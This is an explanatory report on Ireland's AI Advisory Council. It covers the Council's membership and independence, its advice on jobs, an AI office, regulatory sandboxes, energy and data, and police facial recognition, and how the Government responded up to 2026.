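# Ireland's AI Advisory Council: chair, members and advice to government

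## What is the AI Advisory Council, and who sits on it?

Ireland's AI Advisory Council is a group of unpaid experts that the Irish government set up in January 2024 to give it independent advice on artificial intelligence (AI). Patricia Scanlon, an engineer who founded a speech-recognition company, chaired it. The other members came mostly from universities, law and business, and included employees of OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. The Council's main published work is *Helping to Shape Ireland's AI Future*, a report that the government announced in February 2025. The Council's initial two-year term ended around the start of 2026.

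### Origins

The Council grew out of "AI – Here for Good", the national AI strategy that the Government agreed in June 2021 and launched that July. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (renamed Enterprise, Tourism and Employment in 2025; "Department of Enterprise" below) was responsible for the strategy, one strand of which aims for strong public trust in AI. In May 2022 the Government appointed Scanlon to the new role of AI Ambassador, to talk to businesses, schools and institutions about the technology's benefits and risks, according to RTÉ's *Ireland's first AI Ambassador is announced*.

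Dara Calleary, then the Minister of State (a junior minister) with the digital brief, published a progress report on the strategy in August 2023. Its priorities for the coming year included an advisory council, RTÉ reported. Anyone with relevant experience could apply until 4 September, under the terms in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023). Department officials expected AI to cause large disruption within three to five years and wanted a body that could respond faster than the usual policy process. They planned for seven to nine members.

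Calleary told the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament (the Oireachtas), on 12 October 2023 that several hundred people had applied (Oireachtas, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He promised names "in the coming weeks", but took three months to appoint the 14 members. By April 2023, three of them, Scanlon, Barry O'Sullivan and Susan Leavy, were already on a working group with staff from twelve public bodies, according to a list from the Oireachtas (2023). The Council first met on 17 January 2024.

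At that point the European Union was finishing the law that would shape much of the Council's work. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for developing, selling and using AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier systems. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. "High-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, require extensive testing and documentation, while most everyday software carries few duties or none. The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state must arrange its enforcement. It must name authorities to police AI products on its market and others to oversee the bodies that certify high-risk systems. It must also set penalties and provide at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test an AI product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. An early duty was to identify the public bodies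 that already protect fundamental rights, because the Act gives them a right to see documentation on high-risk systems. Ireland met the first deadlines for this, Calleary's successor Niamh Smyth told the Dáil in February 2025, in the Oireachtas' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). States had to name their regulators by 2 August 2025, a date that ICCL, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had publicised. The Council has no part in enforcement, which is coordinated by a separate body, the AI Office of Ireland. That office got its chairwoman and board only in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

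### Mandate and reporting line

The Government gave the Council three functions. The Council answers specific government requests for guidance on emerging issues in AI. It draws up its own workplan and advises on whatever it considers most pressing. It also communicates with the public, for example through media interviews or appearances at events, with the aim of "demystifying" AI and promoting trustworthy uses of it.

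The Council can choose its own subjects, which is its main difference from a panel that officials consult when they please. Under the 2023 call, this self-directed work must have "due regard" to existing government policies and avoid duplicating those already under way, including the national AI strategy and the digital strategy. The Department of Enterprise also stressed that the Council would supplement the regular policy process and leave in place the forums through which ministers already heard from business, including the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum and the National Competitiveness and Productivity Council. Members could presumably say that they think the national strategy is mistaken, although nothing in the terms encourages them to do so.

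Members serve without pay, though the State may refund travel within Europe. The Council must meet formally at least three times a year, and the Department expected each member to give 5 to 15 days annually. For 14 members, that totals 70 to 210 working days, less than one full-time employee would work in a year. The Department provides the secretariat, backed by a unit for digital technology and AI that Calleary described to the Dáil in October 2023. Members are responsible for the writing. They can form sub-groups of two or more to prepare papers, or commission papers with outside help, for the full Council to consider.

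It is harder to establish how often the Council met. On 20 February 2025, when it had been at work for thirteen months, a deputy asked Smyth in the Dáil how often it was meeting and with whom. According to the Oireachtas transcript, Smyth replied that she had met Scanlon and the members the week before. She praised their expertise and thanked them for volunteering, but did not say how many meetings the Council had held.

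The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's launch notice, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*, lists two official routes for the Council's advice. It can go to the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment, a group of senior ministers, or to individual ministers when they ask. Irish Tech News reported that the Council presented its papers to Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, and to Smyth in February 2025, and that the advice also went to the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister. Neither the call nor the launch notice requires ministers to reply to the advice or sets a deadline for a reply.

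The choice of committee also placed AI under economic policy, although the Council's stated focus was public trust. Ireland had no Cabinet committee devoted to AI during the Council's first term. In October 2026, the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, planned to create one and chair it himself, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026).

### Patricia Scanlon

Scanlon holds a PhD and has worked on speech recognition for more than twenty years, including at Bell Labs and IBM. She founded SoapBox Labs, a Dublin company whose software recognises children's speech, for use in play and in classrooms. The US education company Curriculum Associates bought it in 2023.

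She became AI Ambassador after an open call and told the Business Post, in *Patricia Scanlon*, that she had put herself forward partly to demystify the technology. Her engagements in the first year included conference keynotes in Cork and Dublin, a St Patrick's Day visit to San Francisco and a trip to the OECD and UNESCO in Paris, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ambassador Report on first year of activity*. The 2023 call specified that the AI Ambassador would chair the Council.

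Two official biographies disagree about her current posts. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*, which dates from after the changes of November 2024, still lists her as executive chair of SoapBox Labs and as AI Ambassador since 2022. The Government of Ireland's newer *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* covers the sale of the company, adds a period at Columbia University, and lists no current post except chair of the Council. It does not mention the ambassador role. The newer version is probably the better guide, but it doesn't make clear whether she kept any tie to SoapBox Labs after the sale, or whether and when she stopped being ambassador.

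In an interview with The Irish Times in February 2024, a few weeks after the first meeting, Scanlon called herself a realist, meaning that nobody yet knows how AI will change society. She was firmer on regulation, arguing that technology this powerful needs rules and that social media had shown what happens when companies ask the public to trust them. She rejected the objection that regulation stifles innovation and said that medicine and finance are heavily regulated and still innovate. She saw the EU AI Act as a starting point that would have to change with the technology.

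She was not sure that AI would create new jobs as earlier waves of technology had, and she wanted the State to prepare for any outcome. That meant asking whether the people affected could in practice retrain, given their age and education, and which skills they should learn.

Her account of bias is more open to dispute. Scanlon blamed it on careless design. In her view, a system trained on data that over- or under-represents a group will make more errors about that group, and the fault lies with whoever chose the data. She said that AI built thoughtfully could even be fairer than people, for example by reading a student's CV without regard to gender or to an address in a poor area. She was speaking from experience, since SoapBox Labs had worked hard to make its software work for children of every accent and background. But even if gender and address are removed from a CV, a model may still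 pick up sex or class from a school, a sport or a gap in employment. A system can also be accurate for every group and still serve an unjust purpose. Abeba Birhane, a member of the Council from the start, studies how to audit AI models and their datasets, and Scanlon told the newspaper that she expected differences of opinion among the members.

### The members

Calleary had to choose members with a range of expertise and ensure gender balance. Seven of the first 14 members were women. Applicants from abroad were eligible if they had worked in Ireland's policy context.

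The membership changed once during the first term, as far as the official lists show. By September 2024 the Council had two vacancies. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Call for Expressions of Interest* of that year advertised one for the economics of AI and the other for AI engineering in start-ups and smaller Irish firms. These match the backgrounds of Stephen Kinsella, an economist, and Seán Mullaney, the chief technology officer of a search company, neither of whom is on the later lists. The Government has published no reason for their departure. In November 2024 it appointed three men to fill the two vacancies: Sean Blanchfield, Luca Marchesotti and Jonathan Ruane. That brought the Council to 15 members, still with seven women.

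The posts below follow the newest official biography of each member.

| Field | Member | Post | On the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech technology | Patricia Scanlon (chair) | Founder of SoapBox Labs | From January 2024 |
| AI research | Abeba Birhane | Research fellow and head of the AI Accountability Lab, Trinity College Dublin | From January 2024 |
| AI research | Susan Leavy | Assistant professor, University College Dublin | From January 2024 |
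| AI research | Barry O'Sullivan | Professor, University College Cork | From January 2024 |
| AI research | Alan Smeaton | Professor of computing, Dublin City University | From January 2024 |
| Law | Deirdre Ahern | Professor of law, Trinity College Dublin | From January 2024 |
| Law | Barry Scannell | Partner at the law firm William Fry | From January 2024 |
| Economics | Stephen Kinsella | Professor of economics, University of Limerick | January 2024; off the list by November 2024 |
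| Economics | Jonathan Ruane | Lecturer, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | From November 2024 |
| AI and cloud companies | Emma Redmond | Associate general counsel at OpenAI and head of OpenAI Ireland | From January 2024 |
| AI and cloud companies | Sasha Rubel | Head of AI public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Amazon Web Services | From January 2024 |
| AI and cloud companies | Seán Mullaney | Chief technology officer, Algolia | January 2024; off the list by November 2024 |
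| AI and cloud companies | Sean Blanchfield | Chief executive of the start-up Jentic | From November 2024 |
| AI and cloud companies | Luca Marchesotti | Chief executive of Gemmo.ai | From November 2024 |
| Cybersecurity | Ronan Murphy | Founder of Smarttech247 and GetVisibility | From January 2024 |
| Data analytics | Bronagh Riordan | Partner at EY, earlier at the retailer Primark | From January 2024 |
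| Industrial relations | Bernard Harbor | Former head of communications at the trade union Fórsa | From January 2024 |

O'Sullivan, Leavy and Smeaton all belong to the Insight Centre for Data Analytics, so the academic side is narrower than the spread of universities suggests. The centre announced their appointments together in *Profs O'Sullivan, Leavy and Smeaton appointed to AI Advisory Council* (2024). Labour has one seat, held by Harbor, who supervised the research behind his union's policy on automation. Calleary had promised that workers' experience would have a place on the Council (Oireachtas, 2023), and Harbor's appointment appears to be how he kept that promise. No schoolteacher or working artist is on either list, although the Council went on to advise on schools and the arts.

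### How independent is it?

After November 2024, seven of the 15 members worked for or ran businesses that sell AI or advice about it: Redmond, Rubel, Blanchfield, Marchesotti, Murphy, Riordan and Scannell. In January 2024, five of the 14 members did, or six counting Scanlon, whose official biography still listed her as executive chair of SoapBox Labs. Commercial ties grew over the first term partly because Riordan moved from a retailer to a consultancy, and partly because the Government had asked for a start-up engineer and appointed two.

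The Government's answer is that members serve as private individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and that the Council is a source of expertise, not "a consultative or a representative forum". This argument has some merit, because people who build and sell AI know things about it that civil servants and professors may not, and a council without them would have given weaker advice on some questions. But Calleary made this distinction slightly less clear in the Dáil. When a deputy raised the conflict between private interests and the public good in new technology, he replied that the Council would "collate the many different perspectives on AI", according to the Oireachtas record. Collating perspectives is close to what a representative forum does, and for that purpose it matters a good deal whose perspectives the Council includes.

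The individual-capacity rule is also hard to reconcile with some members' jobs. Amazon Web Services employs Rubel to work on AI policy, so her expertise overlaps with her employer's interest. Redmond runs OpenAI's Irish operation. Scannell advises clients on AI law, and his firm, William Fry, publicised his appointment. On the day of the first meeting, the Business Post's *Open AI, Amazon, and legal execs to sit on state's new AI taskforce* described members as "representatives" of Amazon and OpenAI rather than as individuals.

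Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made the sharpest public criticism of the Council. In *Will Ireland be Big Tech's Lapdog Yet Again?*, Shrishak (2025) objected that a council with an OpenAI lawyer on it had written advice on AI and the creative sector which, in his view, served AI companies better than artists. He wanted the Government to create a separate advisory forum by law, with human rights experts, artists, trade union members and teachers. He points to Redmond's membership and the paper's content, but offers no evidence that she drafted or steered it. Another member, Scannell, knew the artists' side of the dispute, having once been director of legal affairs at the Irish Music Rights Organisation, which acts for songwriters and composers. Shrishak's complaint about who was absent is stronger for artists and teachers, because the membership lists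 show no working artist or schoolteacher, but weaker for trade unions, because Harbor came from one.

The council's independence from the State is also limited. A minister picks the members, can add more at any time and decides whether to replace those who leave. The secretariat is part of a department that is also, in Smyth's words to the Dáil, "focused on driving AI adoption in small businesses". But the members write their own papers and receive no salary that a minister could withdraw.

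Governments often manage ties like these with a register of interests, or a rule that members leave the room when a discussion concerns their employer. The two calls for members, the launch notice and the official membership lists mention neither measure for the Council. The 2023 call mentions the Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015, but only for the Government's ordinary dealings with employers and advocacy groups. The formal terms of reference, the Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* (2025), or the Council's internal procedures may contain such a rule, but neither Calleary nor Smyth cited one when they described the Council to the Dáil.

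## What did the Council advise on jobs, industry and the EU AI Act, and what followed?

On 21 February 2025 the AI Advisory Council published *Helping to Shape Ireland's AI Future*. The report makes recommendations in six areas: skills and work, start-ups and research funding, education, energy and data, facial recognition in policing, and the creative sector. Separate papers cover education, facial recognition and the creative sector in more detail. The Council wrote only about a page each on jobs, industry and regulation, without costings.

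The Council urged the Government to plan for scenarios beyond the expected one. Many economic models assume that businesses will adopt AI gradually, as they did earlier technologies, and the Council thought these models might underestimate both the speed of AI's progress and the size of its effects. It offered no forecast of its own, so its argument supports preparing for several scenarios but doesn't show which is likely. The share of businesses in Ireland using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 14.9% in 2024, according to the Government of Ireland's *National Digital and AI Strategy 2030*. Growth from a low base often looks fast, though, and these figures count firms that use any AI at all, however little work it does.

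Ministers welcomed the report but committed to very little. Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, promised that the Government would consider the Council's views, and Niamh Smyth, the Minister of State for AI, promised "full consideration", according to the Government of Ireland's *Ireland's AI Advisory Council Report to Government* (2025). The closest thing to a detailed reply was the national strategy, which the Government published a year later, on 18 February 2026. It lists 90 deliverables, most with a lead department. The Government did not write it as a reply to the Council, but the list shows which of the Council's ideas had become government plans by then.

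### The AI Observatory

The Council was confident that AI would change the structure of work, with some valuable skills losing their value and new kinds of job appearing. It was much less sure about the total number of jobs or the distribution of income, and did not expect research abroad to settle those questions soon. It concluded that Ireland needed policies that would work in many scenarios, and better measurement to show which scenario was unfolding.

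The Council therefore asked the Government to fund an "AI Observatory", a public source of real-time data. The Observatory would track the labour market, skills, capital flows, quality of life, public attitudes to AI, and the new products and methods that AI makes possible. Policymakers, teachers and workers could use the data, and the Government could use it to explain what was happening in a particular sector. The Irish Times' *Greater debate needed on AI impact on workplace and energy needs* described a body that would gather information from employers and others. The Council did not specify where the data would come from or who would run the Observatory.

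One of its reasons was that Ireland's low unemployment and the early stage of AI adoption could hide the first signs of change. The Council didn't explain how, but when jobs are plentiful, a worker who loses one to software may soon find another, perhaps at lower pay, and appear in the unemployment figures only briefly, if at all. A firm may also stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. The unemployment rate would then stay low while particular occupations shrank, and by the time it rose, many people would already have trained for those occupations.

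Scanlon took this case to the Joint Committee on AI, a committee of both houses of parliament, on 24 June 2025. In an opening statement quoted in The Journal's *Calls for Government to set up watchdog to monitor job losses*, she wrote that nobody could predict the pace or scale of job losses, or whether new jobs would replace the old ones. Without an observatory, she said, Ireland was "navigating tomorrow's changes with yesterday's map". She also asked the committee to weigh the risks of using AI, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, against the risks of failing to use it. If Ireland failed to use AI, it could lose investment and talent, miss benefits in healthcare and education, and end up following AI rules that other countries had written.

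The committee agreed with her about the Observatory and went further. When it published its first report in December 2025, its chair, Malcolm Byrne, set out the main recommendations in The Journal's *Any shifts in employment patterns as a result of AI*. The committee wanted an independent agency to monitor how AI and other technologies affect society and the economy, and to recommend how the State should respond. If employment patterns shifted, for example, the State could offer retraining or make changes to courses.

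The Government's strategy divides this work between an Observatory for Business AI Readiness (OBAIR), which the Department of Enterprise is to set up in early 2027, and a separate National Skills Observatory, due in 2026. In October 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, also announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). This appears to be the forum he had proposed in May, when RTÉ reported that the Government, unions and employers would run it under the Labour Employer Economic Forum. That body conducts "social dialogue on economic and employment issues", according to the Government of Ireland's *Taoiseach chairs meeting of the Labour Employer Economic Forum*.

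| | AI Observatory (the Council's proposal) | OBAIR | National Skills Observatory | Workplace forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Jobs, skills, capital, quality of life, public attitudes | Businesses' use of AI and its impacts | Labour market and skills, including AI skills | Effects of AI and digital change on work |
| Method | Real-time data | Continuous monitoring and research | Data and analysis | Talks between Government, unions and employers |
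| Main users | The public, workers, teachers, policymakers | Government | Government and the skills system | The parties to the talks |
| Who runs it | Left open; the committee wanted an independent agency | Department of Enterprise | Department of Further and Higher Education, with Enterprise | Government, unions and employers |
| Timing | Proposed February 2025 | Due early 2027 | Due 2026 | Announced October 2026 |

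OBAIR's method is close to what the Council wanted. The Government of Ireland justified it on the ground that existing statistics arrive too late for a technology moving this fast, which is also Scanlon's argument. But it is a study of firms. It could record that an insurer has automated its claims desk, and perhaps that the desk has fewer staff, but not what happened to the people who left. The Skills Observatory may cover some of them. Its official description, "data and insights on labour market dynamics and skills development", repeats several phrases from the Council's proposal, which is the best sign that officials consulted the Council's text.

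Neither body has a stated remit to track capital flows, quality of life or public attitudes, and the strategy contains no commitment to publish OBAIR's data. The lack of a commitment to publish matters more than the missing subjects, because the Council wanted workers and teachers to be able to see the figures. The forum will give unions a place to argue about what is happening, but it is no substitute for measurement, and the talks would probably go better with good data.

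Fast data can show that a firm or an occupation is shrinking, but not whether AI is the cause, which limits both the Council's and the Government's versions of the observatory. Interest rates, trade disputes and a fall in demand can all produce the same decline. The Government cites research by the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, an official advisory body, that 63% of employment in Ireland is "exposed" to AI, but an exposed job will not necessarily disappear. The same research found that AI-related jobs had doubled since 2023. An observatory would need to follow comparable occupations or firms over time to say much about causes, and neither the Council nor the Government has described how it would do so.

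By late 2026 Smyth, the minister responsible, was speaking quite directly about job losses. She said AI would affect some people because, in various areas, "it won't take as many humans" (The Irish Times, *'AI Minister' Niamh Smyth*, 2026). OBAIR was still some months from its planned start.

The Council said in February 2025 that it was preparing fuller advice on skills and work. It is unclear whether it ever published that advice. A year later, the Government drew on the Expert Group, rather than on a Council paper, for its account of AI and the Irish labour market.

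### A single AI office

The Council also wanted a dedicated AI office to coordinate Irish AI policy. The office would be "a central point of authority across government", with clear measures of success and a common strategy for all departments. The Council hoped that centralising policy would speed up innovation and give businesses a clear path to compliance with the EU AI Act.

Ireland now has an AI office, but its job is narrower. The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 became law on 21 July 2026 and created the AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* lists its functions. The Office is the single point of contact on the EU AI Act for the European Commission, other authorities and the public. It develops a consistent framework for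 applying that Act in Ireland and gives regulators access to shared technical experts. It must also "drive AI innovation and adoption across Ireland". A seven-member board, which includes two former Council members, oversees the Office.

Three of those functions concern regulation. The duty to promote adoption is broader, but it gives the Office no authority over other departments. Kitson (2026), in *Ireland's AI Office is five weeks away*, told businesses to expect a regulator with "teeth". This seems a little strong for the Office itself, since the Government chose to have existing regulators enforce the EU AI Act, each in its own sector, with the Office coordinating them.

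The wider authority the Council had in mind went to the centre of government. The Department of the Taoiseach drives the national strategy and a Cabinet committee on the economy oversees it, according to the Department's *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026). Another new unit, under the Department of Public Expenditure, is to advise public bodies on using AI. In October 2026 The Irish Times reported that the Taoiseach's planned Cabinet committee on AI would cover regulation and the technology's impact. That committee could come closer to the Council's "central point of authority" than the AI Office does. On clear measures of success, the strategy sets target dates for many deliverables but lists many others as "ongoing".

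The Council's design was not obviously better. An office that coordinates enforcement of the AI Act should be independent of ministers, because the Act also covers public bodies that use AI, but an office that directs strategy across departments needs a minister's political backing. One body would struggle to have both independence and that backing. Under the Government's arrangement, however, a business or citizen with a question about Irish AI policy may still have to work out which of several bodies is responsible, which was the problem the Council wanted to solve.

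The Office's mixed mandate also invites criticism. The Government has asked it both to help make sure that companies obey the law and to "champion AI as a strategic technology". An official judged partly on adoption may be slow to tell a promising company to stop. Byrne argued that the Office must not be "simply a 'thou shalt not' body" and should help small firms, charities and public bodies to use AI safely. He sees regulation and innovation as complementary, which is probably true of most of the Office's daily work, such as explaining the rules to a small firm, but less true of hard cases.

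The EU AI Act obliged every member state to name its authorities, but Ireland could choose whether to create a new statutory body or give the coordinating job to an existing regulator. The Council had argued for a new body before the Government settled the matter in law. Smyth presented the Bill as essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation, according to the Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). The order of events is consistent with the Council having influenced the choice, but no published record shows that its advice was decisive. The parliamentary committee also pressed for an independent, properly funded office in December 2025, after the Government had already announced one.

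### The sandbox and help for start-ups

A company that tests an unfinished product in a regulatory sandbox also gets advice on what the EU AI Act requires, and can correct the product before it has any customers. If the company follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it does not face fines under the Act, although it remains liable for any damage to other people.

According to Trinity College Dublin, Deirdre Ahern, a law professor and Council member, argued at the same Joint Committee hearing in June 2025 that a sandbox would help start-ups in particular, and gave the example of algorithmic bias that leads to discriminatory decisions. Suppose a small company has built software to rank job applicants. In the sandbox it might discover that the software marks down people who have taken time out to raise children, and fix this before an employer rejects anyone because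 of it. Start-ups often can't pay lawyers and auditors to look for such problems, as large companies can, and may not know which of their products the law treats as high-risk.

The EU AI Act already required Ireland to have a sandbox, so the Council focused on speed and scale. It wanted testbeds for several sectors at once, themed calls for proposals, and enough staff to help companies outside the software industry too. Ahern told the committee that Ireland's competitiveness depended on a dedicated sandbox and a well-resourced AI office.

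The plan's weak point is resources. Supervised testing takes skilled people a lot of time, and a regulator that opens testbeds in many sectors may not have enough staff to run any of them well. If places are scarce, the companies that get in gain an advantage over rivals that don't. Supervisors who have helped to shape a product may also find it harder to criticise later. These problems don't rule out a sandbox, but they suggest starting with a few sectors, whereas the Council favoured a broader start.

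The Government has chosen the slower option. In its strategy, it promised to "begin development" of a sandbox in 2026, but elsewhere in the document it made the rather different commitment to establish "Phase 1" that year, with a focus on start-ups and smaller firms. The AI Office is to host the sandbox, though the Department of Enterprise did not include the sandbox in its list of the Office's functions in 2026. It is unclear whether Phase 1 has opened or admitted any companies.

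The Council's other ideas for start-ups had mixed success. It recommended better incentives for investors, training for founders who build a company around AI from the start, and a prominent AI campus, modelled on Station F in Paris, where start-ups would share a site with research labs and meet policymakers. It also suggested speeding up funding decisions by having panels of outside experts assess applications, as Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, does.

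The Government has put more money and new programmes into roughly the same area. Budget 2026 included a further €120 million to help start-ups and growing companies find finance, and raised the research and development tax credit from 30% to 35%. A national accelerator programme for start-ups was due in 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Digital and AI Strategy* says that CeADAR, a state-backed centre for applied AI, receives €1.9 million a year to be a one-stop shop for businesses. In May 2026 Smyth launched an information campaign called "AI – Good for Business", which the Department's *AI* describes as an umbrella for existing supports. The 90 deliverables include neither a Station F-style campus nor expert funding panels. Most of the support is for start-ups in general or for ordinary firms that want to adopt AI, whereas the Council was thinking mainly of companies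 that build it.

### Energy and public data

AI uses electricity in two phases. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of data, typically in specialised facilities abroad. Data centres then run the finished model every time someone uses it, which is called inference. The Council thought that Ireland, which already hosts many data centres, should aim for the inference business. It also said that data centre expansion had halted because the grid was short of capacity and too dependent on fossil fuels.

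The Advisory Council proposed an "AI Energy Council" that would work across existing public bodies, find the bottlenecks and recommend policies on the grid, energy storage, renewables, and the use of waste heat from data centres to heat homes for free. The new body would also lead a public conversation about nuclear power. To win public trust, the Advisory Council wanted the State to assure people that data centres would never cause blackouts in their homes.

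The case against begins with electricity demand. The Government expects data centres to take more than 30% of Ireland's electricity by 2034, and it accepts that their demand has grown faster than the infrastructure to supply it. Inference would add to this load around the clock. New wind and solar farms could supply it, but they could otherwise replace fossil fuels in supplying everyone else. Free heating would help few households beyond those near a data centre with a pipe network to carry the heat. The energy council could only recommend new grid infrastructure, not build it.

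The Government accepted the aim but took a different approach. The strategy described Ireland as well placed to "lead in hosting AI inference workloads", but did not include an AI Energy Council among its deliverables, and the Government does not appear to have explained why. Instead, it published a Large Energy User Action Plan in January 2026, under which the State will identify a limited number of sites for energy-intensive industries, including AI data centres, and develop them alongside renewable power. This addresses the bottleneck more directly than another advisory body would have. However, the plan is for investment after 2030, which is late if the Council was right about how fast AI is advancing.

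Public bodies hold media archives and health records that AI developers would like to train on. The Council regarded these as national assets and suggested that Ireland ask the EU to change the Open Data Directive, the law on the reuse of public-sector information. The change would let public bodies give AI firms preferential access to valuable data if the firms are Irish or European, or carry out significant research in Ireland or the EU.

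That last condition makes the plan less likely to achieve "sovereignty", the Council's word for Ireland having its own AI capability. The Government counts eight leading AI model providers with their main EU base in Ireland, and a large American company with a research team in Dublin might qualify for preferential access. A stricter test would exclude such companies but might annoy some of the country's most important investors. Preferential access under either test also conflicts with the usual principle of open data, that anyone may reuse it on the same terms. Health records are a further difficulty because patients gave that information to get treatment. The Council called for safeguards, but the sentence listing them breaks off in the published report after "privacy, security and".

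The Government of Ireland also called data a "national asset" in 2026, but did not adopt the idea of preferential access. It is relying on European schemes, mainly the European Health Data Space, which is to give companies based in Ireland access to standardised health data from across the EU in a controlled environment.

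## What did the Council advise on facial recognition, schools and the arts, and what followed?

The Council wrote longer papers on police use of facial recognition, generative AI in education, and AI's effects on the creative sector. A sub-group of five or six members drafted each paper for the full Council. None of the papers mentions a request from a ministry, so the Council probably chose the subjects itself, under its power to set its own workplan.

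### Facial recognition by the police

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares an image of a face with other images to find a match. In June 2023 the Government decided to let An Garda Síochána, the Irish police, use biometric technologies, including FRT, and it published an outline bill that December. The AI Advisory Council published *FRT Use by An Garda Síochána* in June 2024. The Council did not oppose police FRT in principle, and accepted that it could speed up investigations and help to find missing people. But it advised the State not to buy or deploy any system until independent experts had tested it in conditions relevant to Irish policing.

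Gardaí (Irish police officers) had cited an accuracy of 99% for one algorithm, from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Council objected that NIST had used clear, well-lit photographs of cooperative people, such as passport photos and mugshots, while gardaí would use footage from CCTV and body cameras. It also objected that a single average hides differences between groups. To show how large these differences could be, the Council applied NIST's false match rates to Croke Park, a Dublin stadium that holds 82,300 people. The software would produce about 10 false matches if everyone there were a European man aged 20 to 35, and about 584, almost 60 times as many, if everyone were a West African woman.

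Even a low error rate produces many errors in a large search. Suppose gardaí compare a suspect's image with 100,000 images of other people, using software with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. They should expect about 100 false matches. If the suspect is also in the collection and the software finds him, he is one of about 101 candidates. For a suspect from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100, they should expect about 1,000 false matches. Police can set the software to require a closer resemblance, but then it misses more true matches. The Council did not discuss this trade-off, although the tests it wanted would help police choose a sensible setting.

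The Council thought the safeguard usually offered, having an officer check every match, was inadequate because studies had found that the software's suggestions can bias the person reviewing them.

Much of the case for FRT rests on the volume of footage that gardaí have to watch. The Irish Examiner's *Facial recognition technology* gave the example of the Dublin riot of November 2023, after which gardaí had to identify the people involved. The Joint Committee on Justice, which examined the outline bill in February 2024, accepted that FRT would save police time and resources but wanted strong safeguards. In *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, parliamentary researcher McLaughlin (2025) noted that the memorandum accompanying the Bill did not show how FRT would meet the legal tests of necessity and proportionality.

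One argument against any police use of facial recognition applies however accurate the software is. People may stay away from a protest or a meeting if they know that police can search footage of them afterwards. The UCD Centre for Digital Policy's *The democratic and technical requirements for policing facial recognition technologies* cited bans in more than 20 American cities between 2019 and 2021, and an earlier report in which the Joint Committee on Justice recommended that gardaí not use the technology. The bans show that a complete prohibition is workable, but not that it is right. The police's own record is perhaps more telling. According to McLaughlin, the Data Protection Commission found in 2019 that An Garda Síochána had failed to test whether its number-plate cameras were necessary.

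The Council shared some of this concern, calling "gradual mission creep" towards mass surveillance a legitimate worry. *AI advisory group warns of potential for mass surveillance* (The Irish Times, 2025) led with that phrase. Testing cannot prevent mission creep, so the Council also set legal conditions.

### The 2026 Act

The *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* became law on 16 July 2026. It allows gardaí and civilian police staff to carry out "biometric analysis" of faces and other physical or behavioural features, but only retrospectively, not in real time, and only with material obtained in an investigation. They may use it only to deal with offences that carry at least five years in prison, protect the security of the State, find missing people, and cooperate with foreign police.

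| The Council's condition | The 2026 Act |
|---|---|
| Primary legislation that names the uses | Lists the permitted purposes |
| Independent testing in Irish conditions before purchase | No requirement |
| A dedicated procurement framework | None |
| A fundamental rights assessment before purchase and use | A human rights assessment of the draft code of practice |
| Approval by a trained judge | None |
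| Detailed rules in secondary legislation rather than a code of practice | A code of practice, which takes effect by ministerial order once both houses approve it |
| Periodic independent audits | A designated judge reviews how the powers operate and reports at least once a year |

The Act's most important omission is independent testing. Instead, a member of Garda personnel must review each result and decide that it is of "sufficient reliability", a phrase the Act does not define. The reviewer can belong to the team running the investigation. The Council had warned against relying on this kind of human check, which is the Act's main safeguard against error.

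The Department of Justice could still commission tests, and equality law may give it reason to. The Council cited *Bridges*, a 2020 case in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police because the force had never satisfied itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The ruling does not bind Irish courts, but Irish public bodies have a similar equality duty.

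Critics of the Bill focused on the term "biometric analysis", which does not appear in the EU AI Act. The Irish Act distinguishes this from "biometric identification", which means comparing a person's features with a database of named individuals and which the Act does not permit. The distinction matters because the EU AI Act requires police to request authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, when they use a high-risk system to identify people from recorded footage. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, argued that the new term was a way to "sidestep" such safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. Jim O'Callaghan, the Minister for Justice, replied that the EU AI Act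 applies directly whatever the Oireachtas does, and that analysis only filters and sorts material to speed up investigations.

O'Callaghan is right that an Irish definition cannot cancel an EU duty, but it can leave gardaí unsure whether the duty applies. The software's task is similar in both cases. Officers may compare a photograph of a named suspect with hours of footage if they obtained both in the investigation. Having no database limits whose faces they can search for, but each comparison can still produce a false match.

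The Act lets gardaí use biometric data to "localise" a known person but doesn't define the word. Costello and Cronin also objected to this in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights*, asking whether "localise" meant a search of one place over a short period or prolonged tracking of someone's movements and contacts. The answer will depend on the code of practice, which the Garda Commissioner drafts and which must set geographical and time limits.

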